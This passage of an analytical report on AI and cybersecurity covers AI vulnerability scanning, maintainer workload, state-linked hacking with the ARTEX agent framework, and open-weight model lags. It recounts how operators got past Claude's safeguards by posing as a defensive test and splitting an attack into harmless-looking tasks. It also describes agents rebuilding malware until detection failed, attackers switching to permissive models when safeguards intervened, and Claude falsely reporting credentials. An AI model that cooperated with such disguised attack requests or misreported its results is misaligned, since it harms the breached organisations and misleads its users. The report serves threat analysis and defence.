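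*Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) gives two more maintainers' experiences. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL counted two false reports out of 74. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used download tool curl, said the scanner helped find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in recent years. These are established projects whose maintainers volunteered for the trial and may cope with raw reports better than most. In its terms of use, Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000 and warns that a proposed patch could break the code.

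Duplicates may be a bigger burden than errors. The count of unreviewed reports fell from roughly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reports that repeated its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. If the two figures cover the same reports, about a third of what maintainers received was repetition or error.

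OSS Scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner, but someone still has to check them and write the fixes. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified serious reports, so a project with one exhausted volunteer benefits least. Money helps somewhat. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help maintainers sort and repair reported flaws. Anthropic adds $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, but these pay for model use, not maintainers' hours.

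The service also weakens one argument for wide access. Maintainers receive the findings of Anthropic's strongest models but not the models themselves, so many projects can benefit while few people have the capability. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a similar approach. In August 2026 the foundation, which looks after several hundred open-source projects, had its central security staff scan 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5 and pass the findings to the teams that own the code. Central scanning also creates a security risk, because working exploits end up in many maintainers' mailboxes before any patch exists.

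### What additional users could find

A central scan covers only the code that its operator can see and chooses to check. By November Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, generally ones that many other programs depend on. Anthropic cannot see a factory's control software, a tax office's decades-old COBOL or a payroll package that only a few hundred firms in one country use. The organisations that run such software know it exists and may have the right to inspect it, but few of them would appear on a partner list, even the longer one Anthropic announced in June.

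Many flaws lie in how software is installed rather than in the software itself. A hospital's booking program might be sound, for example, but the hospital may have connected it to an old database through an account with far too many privileges. Scanning the program's public code wouldn't reveal this, but the hospital's own technician could find the flaw and fix it that afternoon without asking a maintainer for a patch.

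Apache's experience shows how much local knowledge helps. Before the scans, 75 project teams described what their software is supposed to protect, which inputs it trusts by design and what it leaves to the operator. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less, because the model did not keep rediscovering the teams' deliberate decisions. Maintainers also had fewer irrelevant findings to read. Apache's security staff ran the model, but they needed help from dozens of other people to get useful results.

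More users also test software in more varied ways. They connect a model to different tools, ask about different risks and try inputs that a standard scan would leave out. The gain is smaller when everyone uses the same model, because they will all miss the kinds of flaw it cannot recognise. Access to several models could reveal more flaws than adding users of one model.

### More reports for the same maintainers

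In shared open-source code, the people who find a flaw usually can't fix it themselves. Suppose a model can detect 20 flaws in a library whose maintainers can check ten reports a week. One coordinated scan gives them two weeks of work. If 50 users run the same model separately and each reports all 20 flaws, the maintainers receive 1,000 reports, which would take almost two years to check and reveal no additional flaws. Software can group some of the duplicates, but two reports may describe the same flaw so differently that a person has to read both.

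Poor reports do more damage. Maintainers who check ten reports a week will find about nine real flaws if 94% of the reports are valid, as in Anthropic's reviewed sample, but only one if a tenth are valid. Wide access makes such a fall likely, because people who know nothing about a project can forward whatever a model produces. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports that many projects have set rules for AI submissions and that some have stopped accepting outside contributions altogether. Projects that refuse all outside contributions may also lose good patches.

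A user could send a finished patch instead of a bug report. Models can draft patches, but someone who understands the program has to check that each one fixes the flaw without causing another. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's August expansion of its scanning service requires a person to review and approve every patch. A project benefits more from an extra user who can review patches than from one who can only run scans.

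Software operators also face a sharp rise in reported vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. New entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A hospital runs only some of the affected software, so its technicians have to work out which of about 350 new entries a day apply to them.

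These problems mostly concern code that belongs to someone else. Wider access helps most when people scan software they can fix themselves, and least when it adds more reports about a few well-known libraries that specialists have already scanned.

### Whether repairs disarm a hostile state

Fixing a flaw takes an exploit away from a hostile state only if the state was relying on that flaw. Before AI models could search code well, researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of over 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in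 products such as web browsers and Android, and estimated that between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. An exploit that stays in a private collection for years has already proved hard for others to find, whereas many researchers search the same parts of browsers. At RAND's rate, a state with ten zero-days would lose about one every two years. At 20%, it would lose two in the first year.

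Different searchers are probably more likely to find the same flaws now that many people search the same code with the same few models. Each repair is therefore more likely to remove a flaw from a state's stock, but a state with a similar model is also more likely to find flaws that defenders have found and not yet fixed. Maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported, so this risk could be large.

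Even very thorough repair can leave a state with a usable flaw. Suppose a state knows of ten flaws in a product and defenders fix 90% of all the product's flaws. If each of the ten has an independent 90% chance of being fixed, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If defenders fix 99% of all flaws, that chance falls to about 10%.

In practice, the chances that each flaw in a state's stock gets fixed are not independent. If a state's ten flaws are all of a kind that models find easily, defenders will tend to fix them together, and at 90% repair the chance that at least one survives could fall towards 10%. But a well-resourced state can test its own stock with the models that defenders use, deploy the exploits that those models would soon reveal, and keep the ones they miss. Those could survive even if defenders fixed 99% of everything else.

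Fixing flaws works better against attacks that need several flaws in sequence, such as one to run code inside a browser and another to escape from its sandbox. If an attack depends on three particular flaws, and each has an independent 50% chance of having been fixed, the attack still works only one time in eight. An attacker with spare flaws may be able to replace a fixed one, but that takes time and uses up the spares.

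Most repairs will never stop an attack, because attackers use very few flaws. Help Net Security reports that, in Google's data, attackers had exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. If the 629 flaws that maintainers patched for Anthropic were average in this respect, attackers would have used one or two of them. The number could well be higher, because Anthropic chose important software and asked its reviewers to put serious flaws first. Google found that half of the vulnerabilities it attributed to AI discovery allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest.

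States can also break into networks without exploiting a software flaw. Washington Technology (2026) cites a briefing on Mythos whose appendix acknowledges that most of the worst recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception of staff or a compromised supplier. Even a fully patched network is open to an attacker who logs in with an employee's password.

### Anderson's symmetry result

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, examined an older form of this dispute in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Open-source advocates said publishing code helped defenders find flaws, while software companies said it helped attackers. Anderson showed that, in an ideal case, publishing code helps both equally.

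He starts from a result that he, Brady and Ball had used for software reliability. After t hours of testing and repair, another hour of testing reveals new flaws at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose that keeping the code secret makes every hour of searching λ times less productive. The defenders' t hours then count for only t/λ, which leaves more flaws behind, and one fully productive hour would reveal λK/t of them. But an attacker's hour also counts for only 1/λ of a fully productive one, so the attacker finds (1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t flaws an hour, the same rate as without secrecy.

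A cyber-capable model makes each hour of searching more productive by some factor g. If defenders and attackers have both had it all along, g cancels out in the same way, and wide access doesn't affect the attacker's success. Anderson offered the result mainly as a baseline for finding the asymmetries that matter in practice.

A new model gives attackers an immediate advantage, because defenders did their earlier testing without it. Suppose a program has had ten years of testing and a model makes everyone's searching ten times as productive. On the day of a general release, attackers find flaws at ten times their old rate. A year later, defenders have added the equivalent of ten more years of testing, which brings the attackers' rate down to five times the old rate. If defenders had had that year as a head start, attackers would have begun at five times the old rate.

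The calculation assumes that defenders repair every flaw as soon as they find it. If they repair only one in eight during the one-year head start, that year adds far less than ten years' worth of protection, and attackers begin at close to the full tenfold rate. A longer head start would help only if the repairs continued. Attackers and defenders may also gain different amounts from the same model. A vendor has the source code, design documents and test systems, which may let it get more from the model, while an attacker can choose the program on which the model does best.

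### How quickly attackers use what becomes public

In November 2026 Google described an operation that automatically turned software patches into attacks. Its investigators found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a framework that connects several AI models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch removed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the search for flaws and their exploitation with no human involved.

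The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operation had gone beyond experiments, although Google's evidence does not show how many of the thefts relied on the automated exploits. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media and education websites, but neither detail establishes a link to a government. Organisations that are slow to install patches face much the same danger whoever runs such a system, because it can use each published patch to start developing a new exploit.

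These attackers can exploit flaws that defenders find and disclose. In 2026, an AI research agent made by Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access products sold by BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. If Hacktron had not found the flaw, an attacker might have discovered it first and kept it secret. Still, customers who had not patched within the first week were worse off than if nobody had found it.

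Models also waste some attackers' time. After patches for two PHP flaws appeared on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work. Defenders then had to check them all in case one worked.

Google's zero-day counts are less clear. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The average for January to August was 11 a month, which implies between nine and ten a month from January to July. August could be the start of a sharp rise or a single bad month. Google cautions that one campaign or one vendor's disclosure schedule can move such small numbers.

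The count of all exploited vulnerabilities rose more steadily, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose by about seven. Zero-days account for about three of those, and flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch existed account for the other four. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploits than to look for new flaws.

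In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the modest growth in zero-day attacks. Models may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or states and exploit brokers may be finding large numbers of them and keeping them hidden. He thinks the second is less likely because so many security researchers are using AI to look for such flaws. Google's count can't show which explanation is right, because it includes a hidden flaw only after someone uses it and a defender notices.

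## What state-linked hackers have done with AI models

State-linked hackers now use AI models to break into networks, and several companies have described how. The dispute over access also depends on what those groups could have done without a model. Investigators can document use fairly easily by recovering an instruction or a transcript, but outsiders can rarely tell how much a model helped, because that requires a comparison with the same group working by hand.

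The strongest groups were already fast. Two Chinese groups exploited React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within 24 hours of its becoming public in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike, which reported the attacks, said this pattern predated the use of frontier models in vulnerability research. Another Chinese group, Murky Panda, affected over 340 American organisations by trying likely passwords on many accounts. CrowdStrike's (2026) description of that campaign doesn't mention AI. Speed or a large number of victims is therefore weak evidence that a model helped, though a model might let a group work faster, attack more targets at once or do things its members lacked the skill to do.

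### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and spent ten days tracing it. In November it attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

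GTG-1002 used the hosted version of Claude with its safeguards in place. The operators told Claude it was working on a defensive test for a security firm, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude surveyed networks, found and exploited flaws, collected credentials and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

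Those percentages measure how much the operators used Claude. The operators had built a framework that connected it to their attack tools, most of which were standard open-source programs. A group able to do that could probably have broken into some of the same organisations by hand, given more people or more time. Claude also claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign is good evidence that a model can save a capable group labour, but weak evidence that Claude taught this group anything. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to look for, so the attribution and the estimate of Claude's share of the work rest on the company's word.

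In a wider analysis of misuse, Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. The riskiest attackers stood out because they let AI agents choose and combine techniques, a practice for which the catalogue has no entry.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a larger set of cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the most extensive case, an operator using the name JackPoterz attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic said the operator's actions aligned with Russian state espionage and matched behaviour linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign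 intelligence service. This is a weaker claim than saying the operator belonged to the group.

Claude helped at several stages, including monitoring whether security products detected the operator's malware. When one did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The operator copied mailboxes from makers of drone components, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent days working out its design and the details of an unannounced product. Other thefts included over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

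If the operator belonged to Midnight Blizzard, little of this required new skill. The American government blames the same Russian service for the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. But the automated rebuilding is faster. Without it, a malware author would have to notice the detection, find its cause and write a new version, and meanwhile the defenders' latest update would protect their customers.

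The same report describes two undergraduates at a Chinese university who had Claude search for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of their workflows, which examined the software inside network appliances, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If most of these were real, the two students matched the output one might expect from a small professional team, and a state could buy the results or hire the students.

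Anthropic said these were its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so they don't show how often state-linked groups use Claude. It also said investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state is responsible, because criminals and lone activists now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. This makes Anthropic's own attributions harder to assess, because the quality of an operator's work is weaker evidence of a link to a known group when a model improves everyone's work.

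### How ARTEX works

Anthropic could observe those operators because they used its hosted service. Most of the state-linked activity that investigators reported in the autumn of 2026 involved ARTEX, a program that works with many models. A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised penetration testing.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, names a target and sets a goal. The process is the same whether the operator is a hospital testing its own network or a spy attacking it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), a model first breaks the goal into objectives, and the program can check whether each is complete. "Planner" agents choose the steps, and "worker" agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The workers add what they find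 to a shared record, which the planners use to choose the next steps. If one route fails, the agents try another, and a final agent reports the results to the operator.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions continued to circulate. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership in November and began selling a professional edition. Microsoft did not link the company to the attacks.

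In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the bureau thought the tool especially effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and warned that it let people with minimal expertise run sophisticated attacks. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), the FBI attributed the attacks to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and named no government.

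On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, some state-sponsored and some financially motivated, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940 and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Adoption is a poor measure of uplift. Salt Typhoon, for example, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, well before ARTEX existed, and reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps.

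### Two Chinese campaigns with ARTEX

Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells cloud backup, to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers used their access to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments at other organisations. The FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers only to "attempted authentication", though some reports say the attackers got into all of them. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of those the attackers tried to enter.

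Microsoft recorded over 151,000 failed sign-ins in another Storm-0940 operation, at a peak rate of 2,900 a minute. Attackers have long guessed passwords at such rates with simple scripts. The model is more useful once a password works, because an agent can immediately examine what the account can reach and decide where to go next. In a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity, Google found that the attackers usually took about four hours to get from a first compromised account deep into a victim's systems, and once took 15 minutes. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026) also describes failures in ARTEX intrusions. Some agents lacked the permissions they needed, security software stopped others from spreading, and in one case several agents appear to have overwritten each other's work.

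CrowdStrike has published the most detailed account of a state-linked group using ARTEX. The group, Vapor Panda, is a Chinese espionage group that the company has tracked since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike tied the controller to the group's infrastructure and recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese.

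The number of victims depends on the standard of evidence. CrowdStrike counted over 200 targets. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this figure includes organisations where the company had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine organisations. The attackers therefore succeeded against between 4% and 70% of their targets, and reports that give only the 140 figure leave out this uncertainty.

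Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's threat research, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, at least 37 times as many. Agents waste many of their commands, but even if only one in ten of ARTEX's was as useful as a person's, the operator would have had the output of nearly four people.

The operator still supplied some of the most important material. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that, for an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from 2022 and another key that apparently came from a 2024 email leak. The agent used the first set to read officials' mail, where it found the settings it needed to use the other key and enter the internal network. An amateur with the same model would not have had those keys. CrowdStrike did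 not name the Greek body. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has separately said that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry, and Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links the two attacks because they look alike.

Experts disagree about how skilled the attackers were. Meyers calls Vapor Panda an already sophisticated group that gained the ability to attack hundreds of organisations at once. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google's Rohit Nambiar describes the campaign as a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. The model mainly added scale if Meyers is right, but it may have supplied much of the skill if Nambiar is. The group's long record of espionage and its store of old stolen keys make Meyers's account more plausible, though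 an experienced organisation can still assign the work to a junior operator.

On 4 December the *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that hackers tied to China may have used ARTEX to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment. Beijing denies such accusations. If investigators confirm the breaches, the case will show that a tool with no new techniques can help attackers get into very valuable networks. To judge how much ARTEX helped, investigators would also need to know how the attackers first got in and what the AI agents did afterwards.

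### Which models the attackers chose

The FBI's alert said that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The bureau attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). Vapor Panda also relied mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

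A November study by the security company Check Point found a similar pattern on ten ARTEX servers whose owners had accidentally exposed their databases. DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often, and three servers had American models configured. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the researchers saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models and continued the attack.

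With only ten servers, the true share with American models could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if the sample were random. The servers' owners had also failed to secure them, and more careful operators may choose different models. The FBI's finding may rest partly on the same servers, in which case the two sources don't fully corroborate each other.

The name in a configuration file may also be misleading about which model an attacker used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker in the South Korean bank attacks cited by the FBI ran Claude Code with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its presence does not prove that the attacker used Claude. Conversely, a file may name another model when Claude answered the requests. Anthropic alleged in September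 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Nobody has shown that this happened in an ARTEX attack.

These cases also provide little evidence of what state-linked groups would gain from a better model. Investigators did not report in any of them that such a group had used GPT-6 Astra or a Mythos-class model with its safeguards removed. The attackers used cheaper models or filtered ones, but AISI's tests suggest that the strongest models can complete attacks on which older ones fail.

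### Uplift for strong states, weaker states and criminals

The evidence suggests that AI mainly helps strong states attack faster and at greater scale. Microsoft said that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that most attackers still go after known, unfixed weaknesses, but faster and in greater numbers (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

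One smaller campaign allows a rough comparison of manual and automated work. The security company Kaspersky studied attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by Chinese-speaking operators, whom it did not link to a known group. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring and paused for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which did an initial survey of the machine in two minutes and mapped the wider network in about five hours. A few days later, the attackers needed less than an hour to spread to other machines and export a database. The stages differed in difficulty, so the times don't give an exact ratio.

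Greater scale can be valuable even if each attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose a team working by hand attacks five organisations a month and gets into two. With AI agents, it attacks 200 and gets into ten. Its success rate has fallen from 40% to 5%, but it has more victims and can still assign its best people to its most important targets. This helps a state that wants information from many ministries and suppliers much more than one that wants to get into a single well-defended target, where a failed attack may alert the defenders.

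In a passage quoted by National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike said that agents probably also let a single operator use a wider range of techniques than would be feasible by hand. A specialist in web applications could then move on to attacking a cloud service without waiting for a colleague who knows it. This would save a large agency time, but a small contractor may have no such colleague.

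Weaker states could therefore gain more, but the published cases give only indirect support for this. Microsoft established that two North Korean groups use ARTEX, but not how much better it made them. CrowdStrike found that another North Korean group used AI-enhanced personas to get remote jobs at technology companies. That group accounted for 47% of the state-sponsored hands-on intrusions CrowdStrike saw in the sector. An Iranian group used models such as Google's Gemini for target research and deception, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026). Fluent English and convincing false identities may well be new to some of these operators, but an ordinary chatbot can supply both, so restricting cyber-capable models would not take them away.

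Google's November report also describes a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group altered the settings of Claude Code on victims' computers so that starting the program downloaded malware. This method exploited the victims' use of AI and would work for attackers who had no model themselves, so the case belongs in a count of attacks involving AI but not in an estimate of uplift.

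The clearest signs of new skill come from criminals. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried out the South Korean bank attacks, which exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. Neither case shows what the attackers could have done before they used AI, but small groups rarely manage so many intrusions by hand.

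Some of the operations run from Check Point's ten servers produced little. In one, agents spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. They stole over 300 certificates for signing apps, of which three were usable, and using the model cost between $700 and $1,500, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). In another, the agents pursued 292 objectives while trying to steal cryptocurrency and reported 230 security findings, but the attacker earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. An operator who depends on the model for expertise may not notice this error, which a skilled thief would have caught.

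The first operation also indicates what such work costs a state. It processed about 36 billion tokens, so the price was between two and four cents per million. At that rate, the 1.4 billion input tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents used in one intrusion would cost between $27 and $58. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that CrowdStrike told Korean reporters the group may have cut its costs further by running models on its own machines. A large intelligence service would hardly notice either sum. It saves the time of trained people, who are much harder to add than computers.

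In February 2026 Google said that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools. By November it had seen suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such tools, and had evidence that one of them was building its own framework, probably for spying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. The exploit_agent operation had already worked without human involvement, but Google did not link it to a state.

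### Which operations investigators can see

Anthropic could estimate how GTG-1002 split the work between people and the model because it hosted the model and had the records. No developer has such records for a downloaded model. Counts of published cases therefore tend to overstate the share of attacks that use hosted American models, and they can't show how often attackers use downloaded ones.

Investigators have learned the details of other operations mainly from attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike learned about the South Korean bank attacks partly from prompts and session histories that the attacker had left in public directories. Those directories had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). Check Point found 1,608 live ARTEX servers that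 anyone could reach, but could read the databases of only ten. There are other servers behind firewalls that this kind of search cannot find.

The security company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX hosts, of which 155 were also running at least one other tool common in cyberattacks. Some of the rest probably belonged to legitimate testers, and some of the 155 may have too, so the number of servers is not a count of attackers either.

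Amazon gathered evidence more deliberately, by running decoys that imitated AI model services. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents connected to the decoys and sent requests that contained records of their own campaigns. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several separate groups with links to China. Those links do not establish that a government directed the groups, and the most prominent campaign stole access to AI models, which criminals also want.

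Evidence from a victim's network can show that an attacker used an AI tool without showing what the AI did. In December Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft traced the attack to a server running CyberStrikeAI, a tool similar to ARTEX, but said this did not reveal how the operator and the AI had divided the work, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

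Noisy attacks are also easier to find. By default, ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries, and the NCSC says that such tools trade stealth for speed. A strong state could instead use its own computers to search for zero-days with a model, or use a downloaded model to read documents it has already stolen, and neither would leave a trace on a victim's network. Models may therefore help the most capable states more than the published cases suggest, and outside investigators are least able to measure this help.

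## How soon hostile states would get the capability anyway

Restricting a cyber-capable model prevents less harm if hostile states can soon get an equivalent elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for judging open-weight releases, which counts only the harm a release adds to what attackers could already do with existing tools or other models (its marginal risk). The same test applies to any widening of access. If a state would have an equivalent in six months, withholding a model from it prevents at most six months of extra harm.

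A state could build its own model, download one from another country, train one on a hosted model's answers, use someone else's account or steal a model's weights. A developer that narrows access slows only some of these routes.

### Measuring against what attackers already have

The method has six steps. An analyst names the attack and the people who might attempt it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. Next the analyst looks for evidence that the model changes that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

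In early 2024 the researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in their own cybersecurity example, the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and free attack frameworks such as Metasploit. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. They said their judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe now that state-linked groups attack networks with DeepSeek's models. The 2024 finding is therefore out of date, though the method of assessing marginal risk still applies.

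One weakness of the method is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but together they have added 15 points. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework does not cover how to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

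According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made on release day can miss later harm, because people can train an open model further once they have the weights.

### The open-weight lag

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so for China, building a model and downloading one are nearly the same route to the capability. Russia, Iran and North Korea have released nothing comparable, but their hackers can download the Chinese models.

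Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluators have consistently found Chinese models months behind American ones over the past year. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model yet but weaker on cyber tasks than the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Such tests cover only models that evaluators can access. An intelligence service could have a better model that it never released, or could train a public model further on its own collection of exploits.

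AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their release dates. The main test used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

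AISI also ran both models ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. AISI concluded from these comparisons that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

That range understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, which must have been more than seven months. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it came out.

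AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Jack Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that the weakness may be more general, with open models that can look strong sometimes generalising less well than proprietary ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models. However, AISI may slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

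The main caveat is that the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched date from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jump in capability in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At the same lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

### The test of Kimi K3

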